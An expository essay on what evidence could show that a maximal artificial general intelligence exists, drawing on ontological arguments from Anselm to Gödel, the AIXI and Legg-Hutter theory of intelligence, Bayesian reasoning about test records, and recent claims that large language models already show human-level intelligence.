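# What evidence would show that a maximal artificial general intelligence exists

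## What it means to say that a maximal system exists

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system far above human ability across virtually all tasks. A maximal AGI is one that nothing surpasses in capability (how well it does things), in generality (how many kinds of thing it does well) or in benevolence (a stable disposition to act for the good of others). Some people believe, argue or hope that such a system exists or will exist. It is hard to say what a sceptic would have to observe before accepting that one exists, because "maximal" compares a system with others, including some that nobody has tested and perhaps some that nobody has built.

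Definitions of AGI and ASI vary. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many of these tasks, since current models are. They require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually everything people care to do. AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human, doesn't qualify because it is superhuman at only one thing. They also describe a theoretical limit above ASI, a mathematically defined agent called AIXI that no computer can run exactly. Even under this demanding definition, then, an ASI is not necessarily maximal, because something still lies above it. A system could also be maximal among AGIs without being an ASI. A rather mediocre AGI would be, if it were the only AGI in the world.

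### Two claims in one

"A maximal AGI exists" combines an existence claim (some system has general intelligence) with a comparison claim (no system in some class surpasses it). Watching one system prove theorems, write software and plan a building gives evidence for the existence claim. However long it goes on, this doesn't show what the other systems in the class can do, and the comparison claim depends on all of them.

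In *Between Analytic and Empirical*, the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins considers a sentence of this form, "something exists which is insoluble in everything". To verify it by observation, a chemist would have to try some substance in every solvent, including those that nobody has made yet, and a substance that hasn't dissolved in a thousand solvents may dissolve in the next. Even a test with one solvent can be inconclusive, since a sugar lump that sits undissolved in a glass of water doesn't show that sugar is insoluble in water. Falsifying the sentence is no easier, because dissolving one substance rules out only that substance.

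The same difficulties arise when "surpassed by" replaces "soluble in". Finding a better rival shows that a particular system is not maximal, but it does not refute the claim that some system is, since the rival itself may be maximal. A rival that loses now may also win later with a different harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do during a test.

Watkins's remedy is to limit the claim's scope. Nobody knows where to start checking "a mermaid exists", but for "a mermaid exists in this lake" we can search the lake. Similarly, "everybody has a mother" indicates how to find the mother, while "everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" gives no directions, and no amount of failed searching could refute it. The claim that "none of these twelve systems does better on these tasks" resembles the one about mothers, because it specifies what to test. "Nothing anywhere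 could do better" is closer to the soul-mate claim because it gives observers no such directions, though a proof might still settle it one way or the other.

### Above whom, or above what

The comparison class is the set of systems that a maximal system is compared with. People tend to use the word "maximal" with any of four different classes in mind, without saying which.

The most modest claim is that a system is more capable than all humans. The evidence would be a contest between the system and the best people available, on the same tasks and under the same conditions, across a wide range of work. The number of humans is finite, and the likely champions are easy enough to find. But Genewein and colleagues point out that people become more capable with better schooling and tools, so the human standard moves. In the extreme case, humans could match any ASI at any task by building the ASI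 and giving it the task. To rule this out, they fix the comparison group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. This standard is definite, but such a contest would be impossible to stage. The evidence would therefore have to come from smaller groups and shorter problems, and somebody would have to justify extrapolating from them.

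Genewein and colleagues also mention an alternative definition that is easier to test experimentally, under which a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans. Experimenters could try this on a small scale by adding people and seeing whether the results improve. They prefer their other definition, partly because the alternative sets a higher bar, possibly much higher if people can use AI to amplify their own abilities.

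A second class is all existing systems. The observation is again a contest, this time between machines with equal tools and equal budgets. The number of systems is finite, but the result holds only for the date of the test, since a system released the following month can overturn it. The contest also covers only the systems that testers can access, so if a developer keeps a stronger system in-house, a public contest can't show that its winner is maximal among all existing systems.

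If a proof establishes an upper bound that no member of the class can exceed, then observing a system reach that bound shows, without anyone testing its rivals, that none can surpass it, including those nobody has built. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) gives the example of noughts and crosses, where programs can learn the best strategies by playing against themselves and it is impossible to play more intelligently. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game, but Hutter regards that search as infeasible in practice. (He allows that the universe might just contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player.) So a chess program could be perfect without anyone being able to verify it.

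Most AI tests have a maximum score. No system can score higher than one that reaches this maximum, but another system might still be better at whatever the test was meant to measure. This is why researchers worry about benchmark saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates better systems from worse ones.

The largest class is all possible systems. No contest can include all of them, so the claim needs a proven limit on the performance of any system that could be built, and an observation that a system reaches it. For broad ranges of tasks, the limit itself is a problem. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that for every program that predicts the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, there is a string, itself the output of a program, that it gets wrong at every step. The string is built by running the predictor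 and, at each step, writing down the digit it did not predict. Another predictor gets the same string entirely right by running the program that produces it. So every predictor that anyone could build does worse than another on some string.

Physics sets limits on all possible systems, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase information. But most of the limits people can prove don't directly concern the tasks people care about. As Genewein and colleagues observe, physical limits don't make it easy to say whether a particular feat, such as "curing" ageing, is possible for an ASI. A system could be very far below the physical limits on computation and still be as good at medicine as anything can be, or it could be close to those limits and use its computation wastefully.

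### Maximal and maximum

Here, one system surpasses another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose system A scores 9, 4 and 6 on three tasks and system B scores 5, 8 and 6. A does better on the first task and B does better on the second, so neither surpasses the other. In a class containing only these two systems, both are maximal, but neither is a maximum, because a maximum must be at least as great as everything in the class.

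A newcomer scoring 9, 8 and 6 would surpass both A and B and be a maximum. One scoring 1, 1 and 7 would join A and B as a maximal system because of a single extra point on one task. Several systems can therefore be unsurpassed at the same time, even if some of them are poor at most tasks, so being maximal may be only a small achievement. This could happen in practice, since Genewein and colleagues expect that the abilities of real systems may well be jagged, with some strong and others weak by human standards.

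The usual way to force a ranking is to weight the tasks and add up the scores. With equal weights, A and B both get 19. If the first task counts double, A leads by 28 to 24; if the second counts double, B leads by 27 to 23. The same two systems can therefore rank differently depending on the task distribution, meaning the range of tasks a claim covers and the weight each one gets. A sceptic has good reason to ask who picked the weights and whether they did so before the scores came in.

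In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider the widest possible range of tasks. They compare policies, meaning complete rules for what an agent does in every situation, across all environments that a computer could simulate. They prove that if the environments are not weighted, every policy is maximal, even one that repeats a single action forever. Suppose a second policy is claimed to surpass the first. The two must choose differently in some situation. There is an environment that leads to that situation, then gives full reward forever to an agent that chooses as the first policy does and nothing to any other agent. The first policy does better in that environment, so the second does not surpass it.

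No agent can be a maximum over all computable tasks. For each environment that rewards an agent for starting with a step to the left and punishes any other start, another does the opposite, and no policy can do best in both. Every agent is still maximal in the weaker sense, so anyone who wants "maximal" to distinguish between agents has to narrow the set of tasks or weight them.

Even a complete ranking may have nothing at the top. The whole numbers have no greatest member, because adding one to any of them gives a larger one. A ranking with an upper bound can also lack a greatest member. The numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on all stay below 1, but none of them is the largest. Another example is the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. Leike and Hutter report that computable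 policies can come as close as anyone likes to the top score, but that none attains it. So for every system someone could program, another programmable system scores higher, and none is maximal on that measure.

A finite class, by contrast, always has a maximal system. If we start with any system in the class and move to another whenever it surpasses the current one, we never return to an earlier system. Because the class is finite, we must eventually reach a system that no other surpasses. Some existing AI system is therefore unsurpassed by the others, and we need evidence only to determine which one it is and whether it is an AGI.

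### What counts as evidence

Evidence for a claim is anything that is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, the Bayesian approach, which treats belief as a matter of probability, centres on this idea that data confirm a hypothesis when its truth makes them probable. The strength of the evidence is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards.

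A system that is perfect at a kind of task passes every test of it with probability 1. A system that is merely very good might pass each test with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability of 100 passes in a row is then 1 for the perfect system and 0.999 to the power 100, or about 0.905, for the very good one. The ratio is about 1.1, so 100 straight passes barely change the odds that a system is perfect rather than very good.

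After 10,000 passes, the rival's figure has shrunk to about 0.000045 and the ratio is about 22,000. That is strong evidence by most standards, though someone who began at a million to one against perfection would still be at about 45 to one against. If the rival instead passes each test with probability 0.999999, the same 10,000 passes multiply the odds for perfection by only about 1.01, and the testers would need about ten million passes to reach a factor of 22,000. As a rule of thumb, a clean record starts to count against a given failure rate only once the number of tests is well above one divided by that rate, so for any number of tests, some failure rates are too small to detect. A single genuine failure is enough to rule out the perfect hypothesis.

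"Not perfect" covers many failure rates, so the strength of the evidence against it depends on how likely a person thinks each rate is. Suppose a sceptic thinks that if the system isn't perfect, the two failure rates above are equally likely. Then the 10,000 passes multiply the odds for perfection by about 2, because they nearly rule out the higher rate but are almost no evidence against the lower one. This assumes that the tests are drawn independently from the tasks the claim covers, since 10,000 copies of one question would count as only one test.

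The same arithmetic applies to the comparison claim, where the evidence is a search that finds nothing better. Watkins supposes that a mermaid exists in some region and that an explorer can search only a random tenth of it, so the chance of seeing her is 0.1. Likewise, if the class contains exactly one better system, a search through a random tenth of the class misses it with probability 0.9. If the class contains none, the search is certain to find nothing. A search that finds nothing therefore multiplies the odds that nothing better exists by 1 divided by 0.9, about 1.1 again. If the search covers nine tenths of the class, the factor is 10. If it covers the whole class, it shows that no better system exists, provided the searchers would recognise one when they tested it.

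Watkins then considers larger regions. As the region grows, the search covers a smaller share of it, and for an unlimited region the expectation of seeing anything falls to zero. A search can cover a large share of existing systems, but everything anyone has ever built is a minute fraction of all possible systems and nothing like a random sample of them. Failing to find a better system can still be evidence against the idea that better systems are common and easy to build, but it is very little evidence against the idea that there is one nobody has thought of.

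### Three kinds of sceptic

People who reject the claim that a maximal AGI exists may be rejecting different things. A sceptic about the system accepts the test and the standard but thinks this system falls short, and better results would change their mind. A sceptic about the test accepts the results but denies that they measure general ability or good will, and would want a different test. A sceptic about the concept denies that there is a single scale of general intelligence that a system could top, so no test score would persuade them.

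Some mathematics supports scepticism about the concept. The Legg-Hutter score, the most ambitious attempt at a single scale, depends on a reference machine, an idealised computer that determines which environments count as simple and therefore how much weight each one gets. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine gives it a score very close to the maximum. They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, which seems fair, but they had no agreed account of what a natural machine would be, and the best-known attempt to find one had failed. The objection doesn't apply to a claim that specifies its tasks and weights beforehand, but such a claim is only about those tasks.

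## The view that reasoning alone can establish a maximal intelligence

No search can cover all possible systems, so a claim that no possible system surpasses a given one must rely on proof at some point. Philosophers have tried for almost a thousand years to prove by reasoning alone that an unsurpassable being, God, exists. Their proofs are called ontological arguments, and critics have been looking for the faulty step in them for just as long. Anyone who argued from the definition of a maximal AGI to its existence would be repeating these arguments. A modern argument starts from mathematics instead and does prove that something exists, but what it proves to exist is not a machine.

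### Anselm's argument

The first and best known of these arguments comes from Anselm, in *Proslogium*, a short book of 1078. He takes God to be "a being than which nothing greater can be conceived", or the greatest conceivable being for short. (His phrase rules out anything greater but not an equal, so strictly it describes a maximal being and not a maximum.) His opponent is the fool of the Psalms, who denies that God exists. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, we can set out the reasoning roughly like this:

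1. The fool understands the words "the greatest conceivable being".
2. Whatever a person understands exists in that person's understanding, so this being exists at least in the fool's understanding.
3. The fool can conceive of the being as existing in reality too.
4. The being would be greater if it existed in reality than if it existed in the understanding alone.
5. So if it existed in the understanding alone, the fool could conceive of something greater than the greatest conceivable being, which is a contradiction.
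6. Therefore it exists in reality.

At the start, Anselm needs the fool to grant only that God exists in the understanding, not that God is real. He points out that a painter who plans a picture has it in his understanding before he paints it, and doesn't yet think that it exists. Anselm then has to establish that God is real by showing that denying it leads to a contradiction.

In the next chapter Anselm adds that a being whose non-existence is inconceivable is greater than one whose non-existence we can conceive. Twentieth-century philosophers, including Alvin Plantinga, developed a similar idea into what is probably the strongest form of the argument. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. It assumes that God exists in at least one possible world, and that God couldn't exist by luck, so that if God exists in one possible world, God exists in all of them.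 Since our world is one of them, it concludes that God exists. The conclusion follows from the assumptions in S5, a standard logic of possibility and necessity, and the argument doesn't require comparing an idea with a real thing.

But the same logic works just as well in reverse. If God exists in every possible world or in none, and fails to exist in at least one, then God exists in none. To prefer one argument to the other, we need a reason to think God's existence possible that isn't matched by an equally good reason to think God's non-existence possible. Plantinga conceded that his version perhaps doesn't prove its conclusion, and claimed only that the conclusion is rational because the premise is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people who think the conclusion irrational will think the same of the premise.

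### Gaunilo's island

Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, was Anselm's first critic. His *In Behalf of the Fool* describes a lost island richer than any other land. He imagines a man arguing that the island exists in Gaunilo's understanding because he understands the description. The man adds that a real island would be more excellent than an imaginary one, so the most excellent island must be real. Gaunilo says he wouldn't know who was the greater fool, the man for offering this proof or himself for accepting it. He would want the man to show first that the island's excellence is a real and certain fact.

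The objection shows that the argument's steps, if they were good, would prove too much, though it doesn't identify a false one. Anselm's defenders therefore have to find a premise that is true of God and false of the island. Plantinga proposes that knowledge has a maximum, knowing everything, whereas there is no greatest possible island because one can always add another palm tree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counters that too many palm trees spoil an island, so for all we know there is a best mixture. It also replaces the island with the highest conceivable score on a test that has a maximum mark, and nobody would infer from the marking scheme that some candidate had got full marks.

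Anselm replied to Gaunilo that we can conceive the non-existence of anything that has a beginning or an end, consists of parts, or is absent from some place or time. An island has all of these features and the greatest conceivable being has none, so his reasoning applies only to that being. *That Anselm's God Exists and Gaunilo's Island Does Not*, a later defence, formalises this reply by arguing that if we put anything other than God into Anselm's formula, it follows that we both can and cannot think of that thing as not existing. This may well save the argument from the island objection, but it also means that nobody can use the argument to prove that anything else exists.

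### Kant on existence

Some seven centuries later, Kant attacked the whole approach in *Critique of Pure Reason*. It is contradictory to accept that there is a triangle and deny that it has three angles, but not to deny that there is a triangle at all, because that denies the angles too. Similarly, "God is omnipotent" may be true by definition, but "there is no God" contradicts nothing, because it denies the omnipotence along with God. Writing existence into the definition doesn't help, because it then shows only that if there is such a being, it exists.

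Kant's most famous objection is that "being" is not a real predicate, meaning that it adds nothing to the concept of a thing. A hundred real thalers (silver coins) contain no more coins than a hundred possible thalers. If they did, the concept would have left something out, and the real coins wouldn't be the ones Kant had been thinking of. Having the real coins makes him richer, but it doesn't change the concept. Anselm's fourth step assumes that existence makes a being greater, and Kant denies this.

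Proops (2013), in *Kant on the Ontological Argument*, thinks this objection applies more narrowly than people suppose. He reads it as succeeding only against someone who shares a certain commitment of Leibniz's, and he thinks Descartes, who revived the argument in the seventeenth century, did not share it. Another of Kant's objections applies more widely. Leibniz had argued that a being with only positive attributes must be possible, since a contradiction needs a negation. Kant grants that the concept is consistent but denies that this makes the being possible. A consistent concept may still be empty, and we need principles that govern possible experience to find out whether it is.

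Engineers can write a consistent specification that no physical machine could satisfy. Kant writes that we learn of the existence of objects of the senses through some connection with our perceptions, in accordance with empirical laws. Computers are such objects. Kant compares someone who expects to gain knowledge from mere ideas to a merchant who adds a few zeros to his cash account.

### The greatest conceivable AGI

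None of these philosophers wrote about AGI, so the following substitution is only an illustration. A sceptic understands the words "the greatest conceivable AGI", so that AGI exists in the sceptic's understanding. A real AGI is greater than an imaginary one because it can do work. If the greatest conceivable AGI were imaginary, we could conceive of a greater one. That is impossible, so the greatest conceivable AGI exists.

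None of the steps depends on the date, which is one sign that something is wrong. A reader in 1078 could have understood "a made thing that thinks better than any other conceivable made thing", so the argument would have shown that one existed then, nearly nine centuries before anyone built an electronic computer.

Anselm's reply to Gaunilo shows where the argument fails. An AGI has a beginning, because somebody has to build it. It may have an end, because somebody may switch it off, and it has parts, such as chips and code. So we can conceive of it not existing, just as we can with Gaunilo's island. The possible-worlds version fails because it assumes that the thing exists in every world if it exists in any. Engineers might build the greatest conceivable AGI in one possible world and run out of money in another, so its existence in one world doesn't show whether it exists in ours.

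The six-step version wrongly assumes that existing makes a thing greater. Suppose a specification calls for a system that proves every theorem in a certain textbook within an hour. A system built to that specification is far more useful than the specification itself, but it has no ability that the specification left out. Saying that nobody has built the system therefore doesn't contradict the specification. A defender could add to the definition that the maximal AGI exists in every possible world, but it would then have to exist in worlds without engineers, so it would no longer be something that anyone builds.

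Anselm also complains that Gaunilo misquotes him. He says he never claimed to prove the existence of a being "greater than all other beings". Proving that would need a further premise, he says, because we could conceive of a being not existing even if it were greater than everything else that exists. Calling a system maximal among all existing systems is a claim of this kind. Even if Anselm's argument is sound, he didn't think it would establish such a claim on its own.

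### What a computer can confirm

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote a version of the argument that is precise enough for a computer to check. It concerns "positive" properties, and by definition a Godlike being has all of them. In a form amended by the logician Dana Scott, its axioms are:

- for any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both;
- whatever a positive property necessarily entails is positive;
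- being Godlike is positive;
- a positive property is necessarily positive;
- necessary existence is positive.

The proof first shows that, for any positive property, something could have it. A property that nothing could have entails every property, since it has no possible counterexamples. If such a property were positive, every property and its negation would be positive too, which the first axiom forbids. Being Godlike is positive, so a Godlike being is possible. The proof then uses the remaining axioms to get from possible existence to necessary existence, much as the argument about possible worlds does.

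Benzmüller (2022), in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, reports that he and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo checked Gödel's argument with automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for formal proofs. The programs confirmed every step of Scott's version but derived a contradiction from Gödel's own. Gödel had defined a thing's essence as a property that necessarily entails all its other properties, without requiring that the thing have that property. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, then counts as an essence of everything. On Gödel's definition, something exists necessarily only if its essences are necessarily instantiated, so necessary existence becomes impossible, even though the axioms make it a positive property. Scott had added the missing requirement because it seemed natural to him. Since anything follows from contradictory axioms, Gödel's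 version proves both that God exists and that God does not.

Even the consistent version implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, a consequence called "modal collapse" that Benzmüller (2020) discusses in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer*. If the axioms hold, nobody could have had one more spoon in the kitchen drawer than they do. Most people would count that against the axioms. With the computer's help, Benzmüller found a simpler set that avoids the collapse. His 2022 version has just three axioms: being different from oneself is not positive, whatever a positive property entails is positive, and being Godlike is positive.

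The software treats "positive" as a symbol without a meaning, so we are free to supply one. Suppose we read it as "true of a certain pebble on Brighton beach". The pebble is not different from itself. If the pebble has a property, and everything with that property also has another one, then the pebble has the other one too. And the pebble has all the properties that the pebble has, which is what "Godlike" now means. All three axioms are therefore true of our world, and the theorem that a Godlike being exists is true as well, because the pebble exists. (To conclude that it exists necessarily, we would need the axioms to hold in every possible world, including those without the pebble.)

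On the intended reading, the difficulty is knowing which properties are positive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Gödel's rules imply that a property that nothing could have cannot be positive. Atheists who think nothing could be omnipotent will therefore deny that omnipotence is positive, and they can still accept every step the computer checked. Similarly, a computer-checked proof that a maximal AGI exists would establish that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but a sceptic could still dispute the axioms.

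### AIXI and the highest possible score

A better modern case doesn't try to extract existence from greatness. It defines intelligence as a number and proves that some agent gets the highest one. The number is the Legg-Hutter score, which we can write as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\, V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is a policy and Υ(π) is its score. Each ν is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and the sum runs over all the environments that a computer could simulate. V is the expected total reward for π in ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, with later rewards counting for less. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν to a chosen reference machine, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

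For example, suppose there are only two environments. One takes 3 bits to describe, giving it a weight of 1/8, and the other takes 5 bits, giving it a weight of 1/32. Policy A earns 0.4 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other, so it scores about 0.081. Policy B earns 0.8 and 0.2, so it scores about 0.106. B is more intelligent by this measure because it does better in the simpler environment, which has more weight.

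Suppose someone picks an environment at random, using these weights as the probabilities, and puts the agent in it without telling it which one it is. The agent's expected reward is the sum in the formula, which is its Legg-Hutter score. AIXI is defined as a policy that maximizes this expected reward, so it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score.

AIXI would start with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted as above. After each observation and reward, it would update the weights by Bayes' rule, lowering those of hypotheses that had predicted badly. It would then choose the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future, taking its own later choices into account. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI therefore needs no separate rule for exploring, because it tries something unfamiliar whenever the information is likely enough to increase later reward.

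Mathematicians still had to prove that a best policy exists, since a set of scores can have an upper bound but no highest member. Leike and Hutter guarantee a best policy by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many possible actions and observations, and that distant rewards count for so little that the total weight of all rewards is finite. Unlike Anselm's argument, this is a sound existence proof. But it proves the existence of a function, which assigns an action to every possible history. Such functions exist whether or not any program can compute them, and no program can compute AIXI.

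Leike and Hutter show that a program can score close to AIXI by using a table of AIXI's first moves for every history that might occur, after which it acts arbitrarily. If each step counts for half as much as the one before, a table of the first 10 moves scores within about a thousandth of AIXI, and a table of 20 moves scores within a millionth. With two possible actions and two possible responses at each step, the first table needs about 350,000 entries and the second about 370 billion. For any number of moves, some program contains the right table. However, nobody has a general method for filling the tables in, because a program that could do so for every length would amount to AIXI itself.

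Some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and provably improve as they get more computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence, and are of more theoretical than practical interest. AIXI has the highest average performance, but a specialised system may beat it on a particular benchmark.

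### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

The toy case also shows the theory's weak point, which is that program lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs. On another machine, the environment that took 3 bits might take 5, and the other might take 3. Policy A would then score about 0.138 and policy B 0.05, reversing their ranking.

As the previous section described, Leike and Hutter showed that without weights, every policy is Pareto optimal (the technical term for maximal) across all computable environments, and that any computable policy scores close to the top for some choice of machine. AIXI can also score near the bottom. Suppose an AIXI that uses one machine is measured with another, which gives 99 per cent of the weight to a single environment. In that environment, the AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to full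 reward forever. This AIXI scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

Experience corrects a bad choice of machine in pure prediction, where changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by no more than a constant, but it may not do so for an agent. A predictor can learn from its mistakes because it sees the right answer whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this difference to build what they call a dogmatic prior. They pick any computable policy and give about half the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. Unless the policy's prospects are already very poor, an AIXI with this prior keeps following it and never learns that departing wouldn't have ended its rewards.

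The loss can be large. If the prescribed policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, this AIXI gets a third of the digits right, while flipping a coin would get about half. Allowing only machines that can simulate an ordinary machine with a short translation program may not exclude the biased machine, which may need only about 10 extra bits to do this. Somebody also still has to decide which machine is the ordinary one. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that every remaining optimality result for it is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine.

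### AIXI as a theoretical endpoint

Eleven years later, Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, still put AIXI at the top of the scale of machine intelligence. They write that people often regard the choice of reference machine as irrelevant in the limit, because any universal machine can simulate any other with an interpreter of fixed length. They acknowledge that the choice may still be a problem in practice, and suggest gathering as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on it.

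The point about the interpreter is a good defence of universal prediction but not of AIXI, because a fixed difference in program length is enough to produce an agent that never tries the action that would correct it. Training on data from our own world looks more promising, but the resulting ranking then depends partly on which data somebody collected.

Genewein and colleagues need fairly little from AIXI, though. They say they don't use the Legg-Hutter score literally. They use it to support their picture of intelligence as a continuum with room above the human level and above any ASI that anyone might build, and for that they only need to pick one reasonable universal Turing machine and stick with it. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell engineers how to build a combustion engine. This seems right for their limited purpose, but each choice of machine has its own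 AIXI with the highest score. "The" maximal intelligence is therefore a different function for each choice, and none of these functions could run on a computer.

### What argument can contribute

Observers can use a definition to decide what to look for, but it can't establish that anything exists. Under the Legg-Hutter formula, a claim of maximal general intelligence has to specify which environments count, how much weight each one gets, and how quickly future rewards lose value. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the environments to tasks of current and future human interest. They say AIXI would lose many of its guarantees under a strict limit, while a gentler one would give such tasks more weight.

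Reasoning can also refute some claims without any testing. If a company announced that its program had the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, a sceptic could reject the claim without examining the program, because no program attains that score. A sceptic could also reject the claim that a system earns full reward in every environment, because one of the computable environments never gives any reward, whatever the agent does. For the same reason, even AIXI scores less than 1.

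Finally, proofs can establish upper bounds. AIXI provides one for the average score, and its method of prediction provides another for how much any system can learn from a given amount of data, averaged over all computable environments. Neither is very informative about a particular task, and because the Legg-Hutter score can't be computed exactly, nobody can calculate how far a real system falls below the bound on that score. Narrower bounds, such as physical and computational limits, are easier to use, provided that they are proved. For example, many computer scientists assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. AI systems refuted it in 2026, in work that Genewein and colleagues list as candidate refutations.

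## The view that observed performance already establishes general intelligence

Reasoning alone cannot show that a machine exists, so anyone who believes that an AGI exists has to point to a machine and what it has done. In February 2026, four academics, two of them philosophers, argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence and that the evidence is clear (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). They point to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train LLMs on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next.

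They start from the common informal definition that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Johnson, in the University of California's account of the comment, explains that this takes both breadth (across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). A pocket calculator has depth in arithmetic but no breadth. On this view intelligence is a functional property, meaning that it depends on what a system can do, not on what it is made of, so a general intelligence needn't work like a human brain. It also needn't surpass humans, and it needn't be perfect or master every task, because no human meets that standard.

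### The cascade of evidence

Chen and colleagues don't think any single test could settle the matter. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in its report on their comment, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes them as calling any exact threshold "inevitably arbitrary". They rely instead on a cascade of increasingly demanding evidence. The lowest level, which they name after the Turing test, is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level is revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the best LLMs had already reached the first two levels, and that demanding the third would disqualify almost every human.

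Proponents of this view defend relying on behaviour mainly by arguing that we already do so with each other. We judge whether a colleague understands chemistry by talking to her and watching her solve problems, not by looking inside her head. We usually credit her with general intelligence on much less evidence than we now have about LLMs.

A cascade is strong evidence when no rival explanation covers all of it. A narrow program could win medals in mathematics, and a leaked answer sheet could get a candidate through one law exam, but neither explains good results in mathematics, law, chemistry and poetry together. For LLMs, however, one rival explanation does apply across subjects. Their training text contains worked answers to many of the questions that people set each other, so a hundred exam passes are weaker evidence than a hundred independent tests. Success on problems that were still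 unsolved when the developers collected the text is much better evidence.

### Turing's imitation game

The lowest level goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to identify the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which. The game is appealing because it doesn't require people to agree first on what thinking is.

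Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* comment.) Each interrogator chatted with a human and a machine simultaneously for five minutes, then judged which was human. Jones and Bergen preregistered the study and drew participants from two separate populations. They told some models, but not others, to adopt a humanlike persona. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

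| System | Told to adopt a persona | Games in which interrogators picked it as the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

Interrogators would judge a perfect imitator to be human about 50 per cent of the time, because they would be guessing. GPT-4.5 with a persona did significantly better, so it passed. *AI can seem more human than real humans*, a UC San Diego release about the study's later journal publication, describes the study as the first in which people judged models to be human as often as they did actual humans.

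It is less clear what the test GPT-4.5 passed measures. Jones and Bergen regard it as a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. GPT-4.5's score halves without the instruction to adopt a persona, though removing an instruction doesn't make a model worse at reasoning. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can write working software and ELIZA can't. Whenever GPT-4.5 won, an interrogator had judged a real person to be the machine, which is no reason to doubt that person's intelligence. Jones credits the models with matching people's tone, humour and fallibility, but fallibility is not normally a sign of intelligence. A far more capable system that made no effort to seem human might well fail the test.

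This does little to weaken the argument of Chen and colleagues, who use the Turing test only as the bottom level and rely much more on the expert level.

### How the comment answers objections

Even critics of the comment grant that LLMs have solved some open problems in mathematics. This disproves one prediction of the familiar objection that LLMs are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding and so must fail at truly new problems. One can still deny that LLMs understand anything, but not by claiming that they always fail at new problems.

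Other critics say that LLMs have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. They answer the complaint that LLMs need vastly more data than a child by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level is as good as one who took a single year. On hallucination, in which a model confidently asserts something false, they point out that humans confidently defend false memories too.

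Chen and colleagues also argue that LLMs can be generally intelligent without having bodies or setting their own goals. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. For goals, their example is an imagined Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked.

Commenters on Daily Nous found some of these answers hasty. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then treats the demand for bodily skills as a bias in favour of humans. That is a fair criticism of the wording, but a defender can reply that "cognitive tasks" exclude physical skills such as catching a ball, and that "almost all" allows exceptions.

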